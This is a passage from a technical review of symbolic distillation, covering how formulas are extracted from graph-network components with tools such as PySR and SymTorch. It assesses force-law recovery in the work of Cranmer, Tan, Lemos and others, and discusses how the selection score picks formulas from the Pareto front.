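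One MLP computes H_self and another computes H_pair. The program differentiates H to obtain the motion and trains both MLPs on the result. For gravity, H_self should be p²/2m and H_pair should be −m₁m₂/r. The message, H_pair, is a single number in both two and three dimensions. It must also include the receiving particle's mass, because the derivative of H gives the force directly and no learned node model can supply the factor of m₁.

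Some freedom remains, however. In a system of four particles, each particle belongs to three pairs. H_pair could therefore absorb a third of each particle's kinetic energy and become p₁²/6m₁ + p₂²/6m₂ − m₁m₂/r, while H_self became zero. This is the constant offset in another form, and Cranmer and colleagues add a penalty on H_pair to discourage it. Terms that contain only fixed properties can also appear, since they vanish when the program differentiates. For charged particles the search returned

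0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂,

in which only the first term affects the motion.

The methods differ in what the researcher has to supply beforehand:

| Method | Entries per message | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | D | the number D |
| L1 penalty | 100, most of them near zero | the penalty's weight and a threshold for "near zero" |
| KL penalty | 100, most of them noise | the penalty's weight and a threshold for "noise" |
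| Pruning | 100, reduced to a target | the target |
| Flattened Hamiltonian | 1 | momenta, and a system without friction whose energy is a sum over particles and pairs |

### Why a sum, and what else pins a component down

The derivation depends on the network adding its messages. Consider a network of the form f(combination of the values g(xⱼ)), in which training determines both f and g, and g returns a single number. Other choices of g would give exactly the same predictions, provided that f changed to match:

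| How the network combines the values of g | What g could be replaced by |
|---|---|
| There is only one value | any invertible function of g |
| Maximum | any increasing function of g |
| Product of a fixed number of positive values | c·gᵏ |
| Sum of a fixed number of values (two or more) | a·g + c |
| Sum of a varying number of values | a·g |
| Sum, with a known invertible formula in place of f | nothing else |

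A narrow layer between two MLPs belongs in the first row. If the true intermediate quantity is r, the layer could just as well encode r³ or eʳ. Tan and colleagues also warn that reducing dimensions is not enough for scientific discovery, because a network without suitable structure may spread one function over several components.

Han and colleagues use the structure in the last row, replacing the learned node model with Newton's second law. The network sums the messages sent to a particle and divides by the particle's known mass. A common offset would now change the predicted acceleration, because the node step can no longer subtract it. The message must therefore be the force itself, including m₁, even in a system of only two particles. They report that this network also generalises better to larger systems than the 2020 design. It requires known masses and assumes that no external forces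 act.

Lemos and colleagues had their network learn the masses of the bodies. It divides the summed messages for each body by a number that training adjusts. This division alone does not determine the masses, because multiplying the mass of body i and all the forces on it by any factor λᵢ leaves its acceleration unchanged. But they also built in Newton's third law by computing one message for each pair of bodies and using its negative for the other direction. The forces between bodies i and j can stay equal and opposite only if λᵢ = λⱼ, so the same factor must apply to every body. Setting the Sun's mass to 1 fixes that factor.

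This method can estimate a body's mass only if the body's pull on others is measurable. A small moon's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the motion of the moon's neighbours. Lemos and colleagues found that the less a body influenced the others, the larger the error in its estimated mass tended to be.

Symmetry can also restrict A. If the messages are vectors that rotate with the system, and the node model treats all directions alike, then applying A before a rotation must give the same result as applying it after. In three dimensions, only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this condition for every rotation. The x-entry of the message is then proportional to the x-component of the force, with no contribution from the y- and z-components. The message also cannot contain a constant vector offset, because that would single out a direction. The factor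 of proportionality may still depend on m₁.

*Equi-Euler GraphNet* (2025) combines this symmetry with a simple node step. The network computes each message only from features of the pair, then multiplies the sum of the messages by a constant specific to the receiving body. Lemos and colleagues instead rotated the whole system at random during training, which encourages rotational symmetry but does not guarantee it.

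Known units are of limited help. A learned node model can rescale the messages, so they have no definite units. If the node model uses a fixed division by mass, the messages have units of force, and the search can reject formulas with units of acceleration. But that division already prevents the network from computing accelerations in its messages, so the units mainly shorten the search.

The network can also sum quantities other than forces and energies. Finite volume schemes simulate heat or fluids by dividing a region into cells and updating each cell according to the flow from its neighbours. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trained a network on the heat equation and applied symbolic regression to its aggregation and update functions. This recovered the standard first-order scheme exactly.

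A restriction helps only if it is true of the system. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023) describes an experiment on dust particles in an ionised gas, where external forces act as well as forces between particles. An unrestricted network could add a share of the external force to every message, so the design uses known physical constraints to separate external forces from those between particles. Newton's third law would be the wrong constraint here because ions streaming past each particle leave a wake behind it, so the effective forces between two particles need not be equal and opposite.

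## Recording a component and running the search

A well-designed network contains an MLP that computes one quantity, such as the force between two particles. To distil the MLP, the researcher records its inputs and outputs in a table and passes the table to a search program. SymTorch wraps the MLP and records the table using small functions called hooks. According to its documentation, SymTorch can also wrap any callable function, including models built with other libraries.

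### Choosing outputs and inputs to record

A formula returns a single number, so Tan and colleagues run a separate search for each output of a component. An edge model with 100 outputs would need 100 searches, most of them for outputs that the node model doesn't use. Cranmer and colleagues therefore fit only the output with the largest standard deviation, while Tan and colleagues fit the top two. One output is enough to reveal the form of a force law, but replacing the edge model requires a formula for every output that the node model uses.

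Standard deviation is an imperfect guide to importance, because the node model can multiply a small entry by a large weight. It would be misleading in networks trained with the KL penalty, because their unused entries contain only noise. For those networks, both groups rank entries by the penalty term μ² + σ² − log σ². A more direct test is to replace an entry with its average and measure how much the predictions worsen.

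Both groups recorded 5,000 input-output pairs for each force law. A short formula has few constants and the recorded outputs contain no measurement noise, so a much larger sample would mostly slow the search. But a random sample can include too few examples from important regions. Cranmer and colleagues' simulations draw each starting coordinate from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In two dimensions, only about 12 of 5,000 random pairs of particles would start less than 0.1 apart, where a 1/r² force is at least 100 times as strong as at r = 1.

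Cranmer and colleagues took their pairs from the training data, and Tan and colleagues took theirs from the test data. Training and test data come from the same simulations, so the choice should hardly affect the formula, but points used in the search can't also be used to test it. For the physics-informed networks, Tan and colleagues drew new points uniformly from the whole domain. A researcher can do this with any network, but should stay within the region that training covered. Outside it, a ReLU network extrapolates linearly, and the search would fit that linear behavior. For a node model, the safest inputs are summed messages recorded while the whole network runs.

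### What the choice of variables gives away

The edge model of Tan and colleagues takes 12 numbers: the charge, mass, and two-dimensional position and velocity of each of two particles. They gave their search only seven variables, which were Δx, Δy, r, the two masses and the two charges. These variables make the target formula much shorter. The expression m₂Δx/r³ has seven nodes, but it would have 19 if written in raw coordinates.

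Each change of variables also tells the search something about the law:

- Using Δx and Δy assumes that only relative position matters. Cranmer and colleagues had already encouraged their networks to learn this by shifting whole systems at random during training.
- Supplying r assumes that the distance between the particles matters. Nothing in the network's structure requires this.
- Leaving out the velocities assumes that the force does not depend on them. This would rule out the damped springs that Cranmer and colleagues also simulated.

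Tan and colleagues added 0.01 to r because the simulator's potentials contain the same constant. A researcher with real measurements would not know this constant.

Their search allowed +, −, ×, 1/x, exp and log, and apparently let exp and log take only a single variable or constant as input. No combination of these operators gives the square root of Δx² + Δy², so the search could not have found the exact 1/r² law without r as an input. The search still had to find the power of r, the role of Δx and Δy, and which masses or charges to include.

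When the law is unknown, the researcher can check some of these assumptions on the network itself. If changing only the velocities barely changes the message, the researcher can reasonably leave them out. A second search without the ready-made variables would show how much the result depends on them.

### Operators and limits on size

Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the four arithmetic operations, powers, exp, log, comparisons and a conditional operator, IF. The search needed IF and the comparisons to return the exact law for the force that switches off at short distances. They counted powers, exp, log and IF as three units of complexity each, so a formula had to gain more accuracy to justify using them.

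SymTorch's default operators are +, ×, 1/x, sin and exp, and sin and exp each have a weight of 3. Subtraction is not included, so the program has to write x − y as x + (−1) × y, which takes five nodes instead of three. Tan and colleagues added subtraction for the force laws.

They also set a maximum complexity of 25. For the 1/r² force in two dimensions, the expected message is

(aΔx + bΔy)m₂/r³ + c,

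which has a complexity of 18 with their operators. In three dimensions it would have 22. A maximum of 15 would have excluded the correct form, whereas a very high maximum would have spent time on formulas too long to interpret.

Users can also limit how operators combine. For the physics-informed networks, Tan and colleagues ruled out sin(sin(x)) and exp(exp(x)). In Cranmer's example, the base of a power can be any expression, but the exponent can have at most three nodes. PySR checks these limits at every mutation and rejects formulas that break them.

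### PySR's search loop

The numbers below are the defaults in Cranmer's 2023 description, and later versions may use others.

1. PySR creates 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas. Each formula has three nodes, such as 3.2 + x₁.
2. It draws 12 formulas from a population for a tournament. It multiplies each formula's error by a penalty that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same complexity. The formula with the lowest result wins with a probability of 90 per cent, the next with 9 per cent, and so on.
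3. It copies the winner and mutates the copy. It may change a constant, swap an operator, add a node, cut a branch down to a single variable or constant, or start again with a random formula. In 1 per cent of cases, it runs two tournaments and swaps branches between the winners instead.
4. If a mutation raises the error by ΔL, the program accepts it with a probability of about exp(−ΔL/0.1T). The "temperature" T falls from 1 to 0 during each round. An increase of 0.1 therefore has a 37 per cent chance at the start but only a 0.005 per cent chance when T is 0.1. The program also favours mutations that lead to a complexity that is currently rare.
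5. The new formula, or an unchanged copy of the winner if the program rejected the mutation, replaces the oldest formula in the population.
6. After 300,000 repetitions of steps 2 to 5, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and adjusts their constants with BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients.
7. It updates the list of the most accurate formulas at each complexity. It then replaces about 5 per cent of each population with formulas from this list and another 5 per cent with the best formulas from other populations. The next round begins at step 2.

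Three features prevent the search from settling too early on one form. Step 5 removes the oldest formula rather than the worst, so a formula's descendants survive only if they keep winning tournaments. The penalty in step 2 keeps roughly equal numbers of formulas at each complexity, so the search always has simple ones to restart from. PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally, because a redundant formula can be a useful step toward a better one. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which equals zero but is one mutation away from x·x − x·y.

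Adjusting the constants matters because a formula with the right form but the wrong constants can fit the data badly. For a bottleneck network trained on the 1/r² force, Cranmer and colleagues list the formula −142m₂Δy/r³ with a mean error of 160, compared with 1,570 for the best single constant. If the coefficient were 1 instead of −142, the formula would be no better than that single constant.

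The same list suggests how a search can reach the law through gradual changes. The error is 1,559 for −0.474Δy, 1,521 for −7.32Δy/r, 914 for −184Δy/r² and 160 for −142m₂Δy/r³. Each formula after the first slightly modifies the previous one and fits better, so selection can favour every step. Finding a law without such intermediate forms depends much more on luck.

Tan and colleagues report these times on an Apple M4 Max chip with 14 processor cores:

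| Target of the search | Input variables | PySR iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge model of a graph network | 7 | 7,000 | about 10 minutes |
| MLP for the Lorenz system | 3 | 400 | 5–10 minutes |
| Each physics-informed network | 1 or 2 | 1,000 | about 5 minutes |
| Each arithmetic task given to a language model | 1 to 6 | 5,000 | 5–15 minutes |

They must have used much smaller rounds than the 2023 defaults, under which 7,000 iterations would involve 84 billion mutations.

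### Joining the formulas and refitting

Once the researcher has picked a formula for the edge model and one for the node model, substituting the first into the second gives a single formula for the prediction.

Errors can build up in this step. Suppose a network's messages are half the true accelerations, so its node model doubles their sum. The searches return 0.525m₂Δx/r³ for the edge model and 2.1 times the summed message for the node model, so each constant is 5 per cent too large. The combined formula is 1.1025 Σ m₂Δx/r³, which is about 10 per cent too large. The researcher should merge 0.525 and 2.1 into one constant, because the data determine only their product. Refitting that constant to the original accelerations would then bring it back to about 1.

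For their dark matter formula, Cranmer and colleagues kept the forms that the two searches had found and refitted all seven constants directly to the training data. Refitting removes the errors introduced into the constants by the network's approximation of the data and the formula's approximation of the network.

If only one component has formulas, one SymTorch command replaces the MLP with them and another restores it. The remaining layers can continue to train because gradients pass through the formulas. In the Lorenz experiment, Tan and colleagues kept the formulas and their constants fixed and trained the linear layer for another 200 passes through the data, compared with up to 3,000 in the original training. PySR can export formulas to PyTorch with trainable constants, so a researcher could also train the constants and the remaining layers together.

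Further training can hide a mistake in the formula, because the other layers may learn to compensate for it. Better predictions after this step are therefore weak evidence that the formula is correct.

### Other ways to search

Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, replace the search over trees with gradient descent. They build the formula from Meijer G-functions, a family of integrals whose parameters determine which function results. Under the definition given in *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models* (2021), one of the simplest cases is zᵇe⁻ᶻ. Moving b smoothly from 0 to 1 turns e⁻ᶻ into ze⁻ᶻ, so the program can change the form of the function by adjusting a number. The review *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) notes that most familiar functions are special cases of the family, but nothing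 in gradient descent makes it stop at the parameter values that give them. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), which published the method, pointed to the limited evaluation and asked whether the resulting models were really interpretable. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) builds its metamodels from simpler functions instead.

Φ-SO uses reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network that writes trial formulas symbol by symbol. Training makes the network more likely to write formulas like the best ones so far. The program allows only formulas with consistent units. After "velocity + length/", for example, the next quantity must be a time. Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023), in *An end-to-end strategy for recovering a free-form potential*, applied Φ-SO to a network that represents the gravitational potential of a galaxy. They trained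 this network on the positions and velocities of synthetic stars, and it matched the true potential with a mean relative error of 0.1 per cent. Φ-SO then recovered the formula, −GM/(b + √(r² + b²)). Units help more here than with a graph network's messages, because a potential has definite units. The test used a simple artificial galaxy and an exact formula for one of the coordinate changes, so it does not show that the method would work on real stars.

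A third type of program uses a transformer trained on billions of synthetic examples, each pairing a data set with the formula that produced it. Given a new data set, the transformer writes a formula directly. Most of the computation is done during training, but the results depend on which formulas the training included. Cranmer gives such a program the lowest of six levels for the range of formulas it can express, because its training equations come from a limited distribution, and notes that users cannot add their own operators. He is comparing it with his own software, but the limitation plausibly applies to distillation, where a message can be an arbitrary mixture of force components plus a constant. Such formulas may be rare in a general training set. A researcher can reduce the risk by refitting the constants and comparing the result with that of an evolutionary search.

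### Fitting a formula near one point

If no short formula fits a network everywhere, SLIME may still find one that fits near a chosen input. Fong and Motani introduced it in 2025 as an alternative to LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear formula to the network's outputs at random points around the input. SLIME allows nonlinear formulas and adds real data points from nearby. In SymTorch's version, the search looks for a formula s that minimises

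Σ π(z)[f(z) − s(z)]² + M Σ [f(z) − s(z)]²,

where f is the network. The first sum runs over the random points, with a weight π that falls with distance from the chosen input. The second runs over the nearest real data points, and M sets their importance.

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on eight data sets, six for classification and two for regression. They trained an MLP on each, chose five inputs at random, and tested the local formulas on 500 new points around each input. For the regression tasks they report R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula no better than the average output. SLIME had the smaller squared error at all ten regression points, but its R² was negative at four of them:

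| Data set | Point | R², LIME | R², SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 1739 | −39.59 | −0.17 |
| California Housing | 4782 | −74.08 | 0.21 |
| California Housing | 4664 | −6.64 | 0.81 |
| California Housing | 77 | −30.12 | −0.07 |
| California Housing | 13014 | −31.57 | −0.18 |
| Concrete | 86 | −22.94 | 0.21 |
| Concrete | 237 | −13.86 | 0.62 |
| Concrete | 232 | −54.81 | −0.74 |
| Concrete | 3 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
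| Concrete | 648 | −9.38 | 0.22 |

Tan and colleagues attribute SLIME's advantage to its ability to capture nonlinear relationships, but LIME's scores are too low for that to be the whole explanation. A constant is a special case of a linear formula, so a linear fit to the same neighbourhood should score at least about zero. LIME ran with its default settings, so it probably fitted a wider region than the one tested. A fairer control would fit a linear formula to SLIME's own sample.

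In classification, SLIME matched the network's probabilities at the chosen input at least as well as LIME in 29 of 30 cases. The exception was point 184 of the Adult data set, which concerns people's incomes. There, the divergence from the network's probabilities was 0.68 for SLIME and zero for LIME. At point 30797 of the same data set, SLIME was close to the network at the input but not around it. Its cross-entropy over the neighbourhood was 15.94, compared with 1.17 for LIME, which means SLIME's formula often gave almost no probability to classes to which the network gave high probability.

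A local formula can also look convincing when it fits the network poorly. At point 1739 of the housing data, SLIME returned −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅, where x₂ is the average number of rooms, x₀ the median income and x₅ the average number of people per household. The formula's R² is −0.17, so a constant would have described the network better there, even though the second term can easily be read as the price rising with income per person.

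## Recovering force laws from graph networks

Simulations with known force laws are the clearest test of symbolic distillation, because researchers can compare the formula from the network with the one in the simulator. Cranmer and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on six laws: 1/r attraction, 1/r² attraction, the force between electric charges, springs, damped springs, and a force that vanishes at short distances. For each law they ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps, with four or eight particles in two or three dimensions. The networks predicted every particle's acceleration from the state of the system at one moment.

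For each system they trained a standard network, with 100 unrestricted entries per message, and three networks with narrowed messages: a bottleneck, an L1 network and a KL network. They then took the strongest message entries, one per spatial dimension, and fitted each with a weighted sum of the true force components. An R² of 1 means the entries are exactly such sums, as they should be in an ideal narrowed network, and an R² of 0 means they have no linear relation to the force. Finally, they ran symbolic regression on the single strongest entry.

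### Accurate networks with unreadable messages

In two dimensions, the results for springs and charges were:

| Network | Springs: R² | Springs: prediction error | Springs: law recovered | Charges: R² | Charges: prediction error | Charges: law recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.032 | 0.047 | no | 0.016 | 49 | no |
| Bottleneck | 1.000 | 0.046 | yes | 0.947 | 50 | yes |
| L1 | 1.000 | 0.045 | yes | 0.004 | 52 | no |
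| KL | 0.883 | 1.7 | yes | 0.185 | 60 | no |

On the spring data, the standard, bottleneck and L1 networks predicted almost equally well, but the true force explains only 3 per cent of the variation in the standard network's strongest message entries and nearly all of it in the other two. Prediction error alone could not identify which of these networks contained a readable force. The KL network's error was 36 times the standard network's, but symbolic regression still recovered the spring law from its messages.

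The L1 network for charges predicted about as well as the bottleneck network, but the strongest entries in its messages were almost unrelated to the force. The L1 penalty does not guarantee narrow messages, but it is unclear why it failed with charges and not with the 1/r² force, which depends on distance in the same way. Cranmer and colleagues decline to generalize about when the method succeeds.

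For the 1/r force in two dimensions, the bottleneck's formula contains m₂ but not m₁, the mass of the receiving particle, so its messages are accelerations. Cranmer and colleagues report an R² of 1.000 when they compare these messages with the true forces. The simulated masses vary so widely that fitting the accelerations directly to the forces would give an R² of only about 0.37. The comparison must therefore have accounted for the missing mass, probably by dividing the true forces by m₁.

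### Successes and failures of the search

Cranmer and colleagues report results for four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. The search recovered the law in all eight cases with the bottleneck, six with L1, four with KL and none with the standard network. Both L1 failures involved charges.

R² predicts these outcomes only roughly. The search recovered the three-dimensional spring law from a KL network with an R² of 0.214 but failed on the two-dimensional 1/r² law with an R² of 0.770. One possible reason is that R² covers two or three entries while the search uses only one, so a single clean entry could yield the law even if the others were poor.

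For springs in two dimensions, the L1 network gave this formula:

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025.

The simulator gives each spring the energy (r − 1)², so the force components are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r). A correct message therefore has the form (aΔx + bΔy)(1 − 1/r) + c. (Cranmer and colleagues print r − 1 in place of 1 − 1/r, which seems to omit a division by r.) The search could have given Δx and Δy different weights in the terms that are divided by r, but it found 0.60 and 1.36 in the undivided terms and 0.60 and 1.37 in the divided ones, so the force almost vanishes at r = 1, the natural length of the spring. This match between the weights is better evidence for the law than a small error alone.

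For springs in three dimensions, the KL network gave

0.57Δy + 0.32Δz,

which lacks the factor 1 − 1/r. That factor is close to 1 at large distances, so the formula can fit distant pairs fairly well. But at distances below 1 the true force changes sign and pushes the particles apart, while this formula still pulls them together.

In the text, Cranmer and colleagues present this formula as a failure, but their table counts the same case as a success. They found the formulas in the text with Eureqa, then switched to PySR for the table because it let them give every law the same settings and number of mutations. They say the two programs gave equivalent results for formulas this simple if they ran long enough. Even so, the contradiction means that a table entry can depend on the program and its running time as well as on the network.

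The table leaves out two cases. Cranmer and colleagues publish no distilled formula for the first, damped springs. For the second, a force that vanishes at short distances, they give a formula in the text whose strength grows as r² beyond r = 2. The main text describes the simulated force in the same way, but the appendix gives an energy of (r − 1)², which implies a force proportional to r − 1. Between r = 2 and r = 4, r² grows fourfold and r − 1 threefold. Over such a short range, a search could return r² when the true force was proportional to r − 1, so the recovery is exact only if the main text describes the simulations correctly.

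### Recovering energies

The flattened Hamiltonian network sums energies instead of forces, so its messages need no narrowing. Cranmer and colleagues report that they could extract the potential energy for all their systems and that the formula for kinetic energy was the same in each. The only potential they print is the one for charges. It has the correct q₁q₂/r term, which is a notable success because the search had failed on charges with both the L1 and the KL network.

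This design's accuracy varied more than that of the others. Its error on three-dimensional springs was 0.010, compared with 0.090 for the L1 network, but its error on three-dimensional charges was 3.5, compared with 0.94. It also did slightly worse than the L1 network on damped springs, where friction removes energy from the system and Hamilton's equations in their usual form do not apply.

### The 2026 replication

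Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment for charges, springs, and the 1/r and 1/r² forces, using four particles in two dimensions and data from the 2020 simulation code. They added networks with pruned messages and searched two entries of each network's messages instead of one. They list these as messages 1 and 2, presumably in order of strength. The table below gives the number of laws, out of four, for which the search returned the right form in two dimensions:

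| Network | 2020, strongest entry | 2026, message 1 | 2026, either message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Bottleneck | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| L1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| KL | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pruning | not tested | 4 | 4 |

If message 1 is indeed the strongest entry, only the standard network's total changed in the like-for-like comparison. The KL total doesn't cover the same set of laws in both years, because the search recovered the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law in 2020, and the reverse in 2026.

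Tan and colleagues were lenient about what they counted as the right form. Among their successes is

m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³

from the L1 network for the 1/r² force. For two particles with Δx = Δy = 0.2, the constant makes up more than half of the sum in brackets. Pruning produced the right form in all eight messages, but one of the formulas for the 1/r force contains a small added constant, and one of those for charges has extra constants and only one of the two directions.

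The standard network's successes were also incomplete. For springs, both message entries contained only Δy, so the network must have carried the x-component of the force in other entries. For the 1/r force, the search failed on the first entry and succeeded on the second. A researcher who does not know the law cannot easily tell which entry to trust.

Several differences might explain why the standard network did better in 2026. Tan and colleagues used MLPs with three hidden layers instead of Cranmer and colleagues' two, and may have trained them for longer. They also had two chances per network to find the law, although this accounts only for the 1/r force. A better search cannot be the whole explanation, because the strongest entries of the 2020 spring network had an R² of 0.032, and no search could have found the spring law in messages so weakly related to the force. The trained networks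 must therefore have differed. Neither paper reports repeated training runs, so the cause could be the extra layer, the length of training or chance.

The replication does confirm that prediction error is a poor guide to whether the force law can be recovered from a network's messages. For charges, the errors were 18.2 for the standard network, 19.1 for the bottleneck and 19.4 for pruning, yet the search recovered the law from the bottleneck and pruned networks but not from the standard one. The KL network for springs had an error of 7.3, close to the standard deviation of the accelerations (7.5), but both of its messages still had the right form.

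### Gravity in the Solar System

Lemos and colleagues moved from invented particles to 31 real bodies: the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms. They took positions and velocities at half-hour intervals from NASA's HORIZONS service, trained on the 30 years from 1980, and used the next three years for validation. Thirty years covers about one orbit of Saturn, but only part of an orbit of Uranus or Neptune.

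The data they call real observations come from HORIZONS, an ephemeris service that calculates positions from models of gravity that astronomers have fitted to observations. The trajectories therefore already follow Newton's law, apart from small corrections, and are much cleaner than a series of telescope measurements. The problem was still harder than the 2020 simulations in some ways, because the network received no masses, many smaller bodies were missing, and the distances and forces varied over several orders of magnitude.

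The network had one MLP, which computed the force between each of the 465 pairs of bodies, and one adjustable number for each body, which served as its mass. Lemos and colleagues used the logarithm of the distance as the MLP's input and the logarithm of the force as its output, to handle the range of distances. They trained the network from ten random starting points and restarted any run that got stuck at a high error.

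The predicted accelerations had a relative squared error of about 0.2 per cent on the validation years. When Lemos and colleagues used them to calculate orbits step by step, the errors accumulated, and the orbits diverged from the true ones after several months. The learned masses had a mean error of 9.1 per cent.

For the search, they recorded 500 outputs of the MLP at moments that training had not used. PySR received the learned masses, the three components of the displacement and the distance r, and could use only +, −, × and ÷. Among more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the highest selection score was

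F = −GM₁M₂**r**/r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies. This is Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues ran the search on the x-component and report similar results for the other two.

The search can find the correct law even when some of the learned masses are wrong. If the network gives a small moon twice its true mass, it also doubles the force on the moon. The force is therefore still proportional to the product of the learned masses, which is the relation the search has to find.

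Lemos and colleagues then replaced the MLP with the formula and retrained the masses and G, which reduced the mean error of the masses from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. Errors tended to be smaller for bodies with more gravitational influence on the others, and this correlation, on logarithmic scales, strengthened from −0.64 to −0.87. The formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from, even with the masses from the first training. With the retrained masses, it did as well as Newton's law with the correct masses.

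To get this result, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the model, gave it only relative positions, and applied random rotations during training. The model still had to learn from the data how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. They acknowledge that they could not have recovered the law without these assumptions, and that spherical coordinates and logarithms made the learning easier. They nevertheless present the study as validation that the method can discover unknown laws. The study supports that claim only for systems in which a researcher can justify similar assumptions without already knowing the law.

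### Hidden properties and missing particles

In laboratory systems, the particles may also differ in properties that nobody has measured, and the recordings may omit some particles. *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (2024) tested both problems on simulations of 960 particles with charges of −1, 1 or 2. The network received the particles' positions but had to learn a hidden property for each one. The three charges give five different products (−2, −1, 1, 2 and 4), so the network had five force curves to learn.

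The network could not predict long trajectories precisely, because its errors accumulated. Symbolic regression still recovered the 1/r² law and the strength of each curve. The researchers treated these strengths as products of charges and used gradient descent to recover the individual charges to within 0.02. The products alone cannot determine the overall sign, because reversing the sign of every charge leaves them unchanged.

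Moderate noise during training made little difference, but removing particles from the data made the results much worse. A particle's acceleration depends on all the forces acting on it, so the network has to account for a missing neighbour's pull with forces from the remaining particles. Adding "ghost" particles to stand in for the missing ones did not notably improve the results.

### Measured systems with unknown forces

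Most tests of force learning have used simulations with known forces. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* (2022) identifies this as a general limitation of machine learning on trajectories and proposes dusty plasmas, in which charged dust floats in an ionised gas, as an experimental test. Physicists still debate how the dust particles interact, and the gas also exerts complicated external forces on them. The study inferred both the interaction and the external forces from the random motion of one or two particles, but it trained its models on simulated trajectories, so its results depend on how accurately the simulator represents the plasma.

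In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) trained a model directly on three-dimensional recordings of many particles from the dusty-plasma experiment, where they could not assume Newton's third law. The model had an R² above 0.99. They had no known force law to compare it with, so they checked it by inferring the particles' masses in two independent ways, which gave consistent results.

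The learned forces were precise enough to measure each particle's charge and the screening length, the distance over which the surrounding gas weakens the electric force. These measurements contradicted common theoretical assumptions about dusty plasmas. Physicists already used a type of formula with a screening length in it, so this discovery about a real system concerns the values and behavior of the constants, whereas the recovery of Newton's law used symbolic regression to find the formula itself.

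*Beyond Scaleup* (2024) describes a method closer to distillation, in which Shi and colleagues search for both the structure of the graph network and the formulas inside it. The method first looks for an efficient way to pass messages between nodes, which determines the skeleton of the formula, and then applies ordinary symbolic regression to each component. Its results include formulas for pedestrians walking in one direction along a corridor. Because pedestrians have no exact law of motion to check these formulas against, the evidence for them has to come from how well they predict the movement of other crowds.

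## Choosing one formula from many

Each formula on the Pareto front describes what the network computes differently. Cranmer et al. and Tan et al. both use the selection score to choose one, so it matters how clearly that score separates the right formula from its neighbours.

### The selection score

The score of formula j on the front is

scoreⱼ = −ln(Eⱼ/Eⱼ₋₁) / (Cⱼ − Cⱼ₋₁),

where E is the error, C is the complexity, and j − 1 is the next simpler formula on the front. The rule picks the formula with the highest score. A score of 0.69 means that each added unit of complexity halved the error. Cranmer and colleagues justify the rule by experience, reporting that it gave the best-recovered solutions in tests on a variety of known equations.

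Their front for the bottleneck network and the two-dimensional 1/r² force, whose simpler formulas illustrated the gradual steps of the search, continues up to complexity 22. The scores below follow from the printed errors and leave out the four simplest formulas:

| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 913.8 | 0.255 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160.3 | 0.435 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131.4 | 0.099 |
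| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69.4 | 0.319 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42.3 | 0.248 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.416 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.012 |

The rule selects the formula of complexity 12 narrowly over the one of complexity 20, even though its error is nearly nine times as large. The shorter formula has the right power of r and the right mass, but it lacks the Δx term, whose coefficient in the longer formula is about 13 per cent of the Δy coefficient. This choice loses little for a researcher who only wants to know how the force depends on distance and mass, but a lot for one who wants to replace the edge model with a formula.

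The same rule works well on the list for the 1/r force. The error falls from 2.48 to 0.47 between complexities 14 and 16, which gives the formula at 16 a score of 0.84. That formula, (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r², has the correct form. The runner-up scores 0.68.

Tan and colleagues print a front for their pruned network on the 1/r² force. Its last five rows are:

| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
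|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.02Δx/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0687 | 0.102 |
| 14 | 0.01m₂Δx/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0513 | 0.146 |
| 16 | 0.01m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0260 | 0.340 |
| 18 | 0.01m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0128 | 0.354 |
| 20 | 0.01(m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0125 | 0.012 |

(The original has two apparent misprints, corrected here. The formula at 18 lacks the factor of 0.01, although its complexity includes one, and the formula at 16 has a minus sign that conflicts with the rows around it.)

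The formula of complexity 18 beats the one of complexity 16 by an even smaller margin, but this close result is harmless because both formulas have the right dependence on distance and mass. They differ only in the direction of the force component that the message contains.

The margins are narrow because a trained network only approximates the law. With exact data, the correct formula would reduce the error almost to zero and score far higher than the others. But when formulas are fitted to a network's outputs, the error can't fall below the network's own deviations from the law, so the correct formula may score no higher than an earlier, partially correct one.

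The rule can also pick formulas that are too long. When Tan and colleagues distilled a small language model's answers to four arithmetic tasks, the correct formula was on the front for three of them, but the rule picked a different formula each time. They take this as a sign that the model mostly gets the tasks right but makes some systematic errors. A formula then scores better if it describes the errors too.

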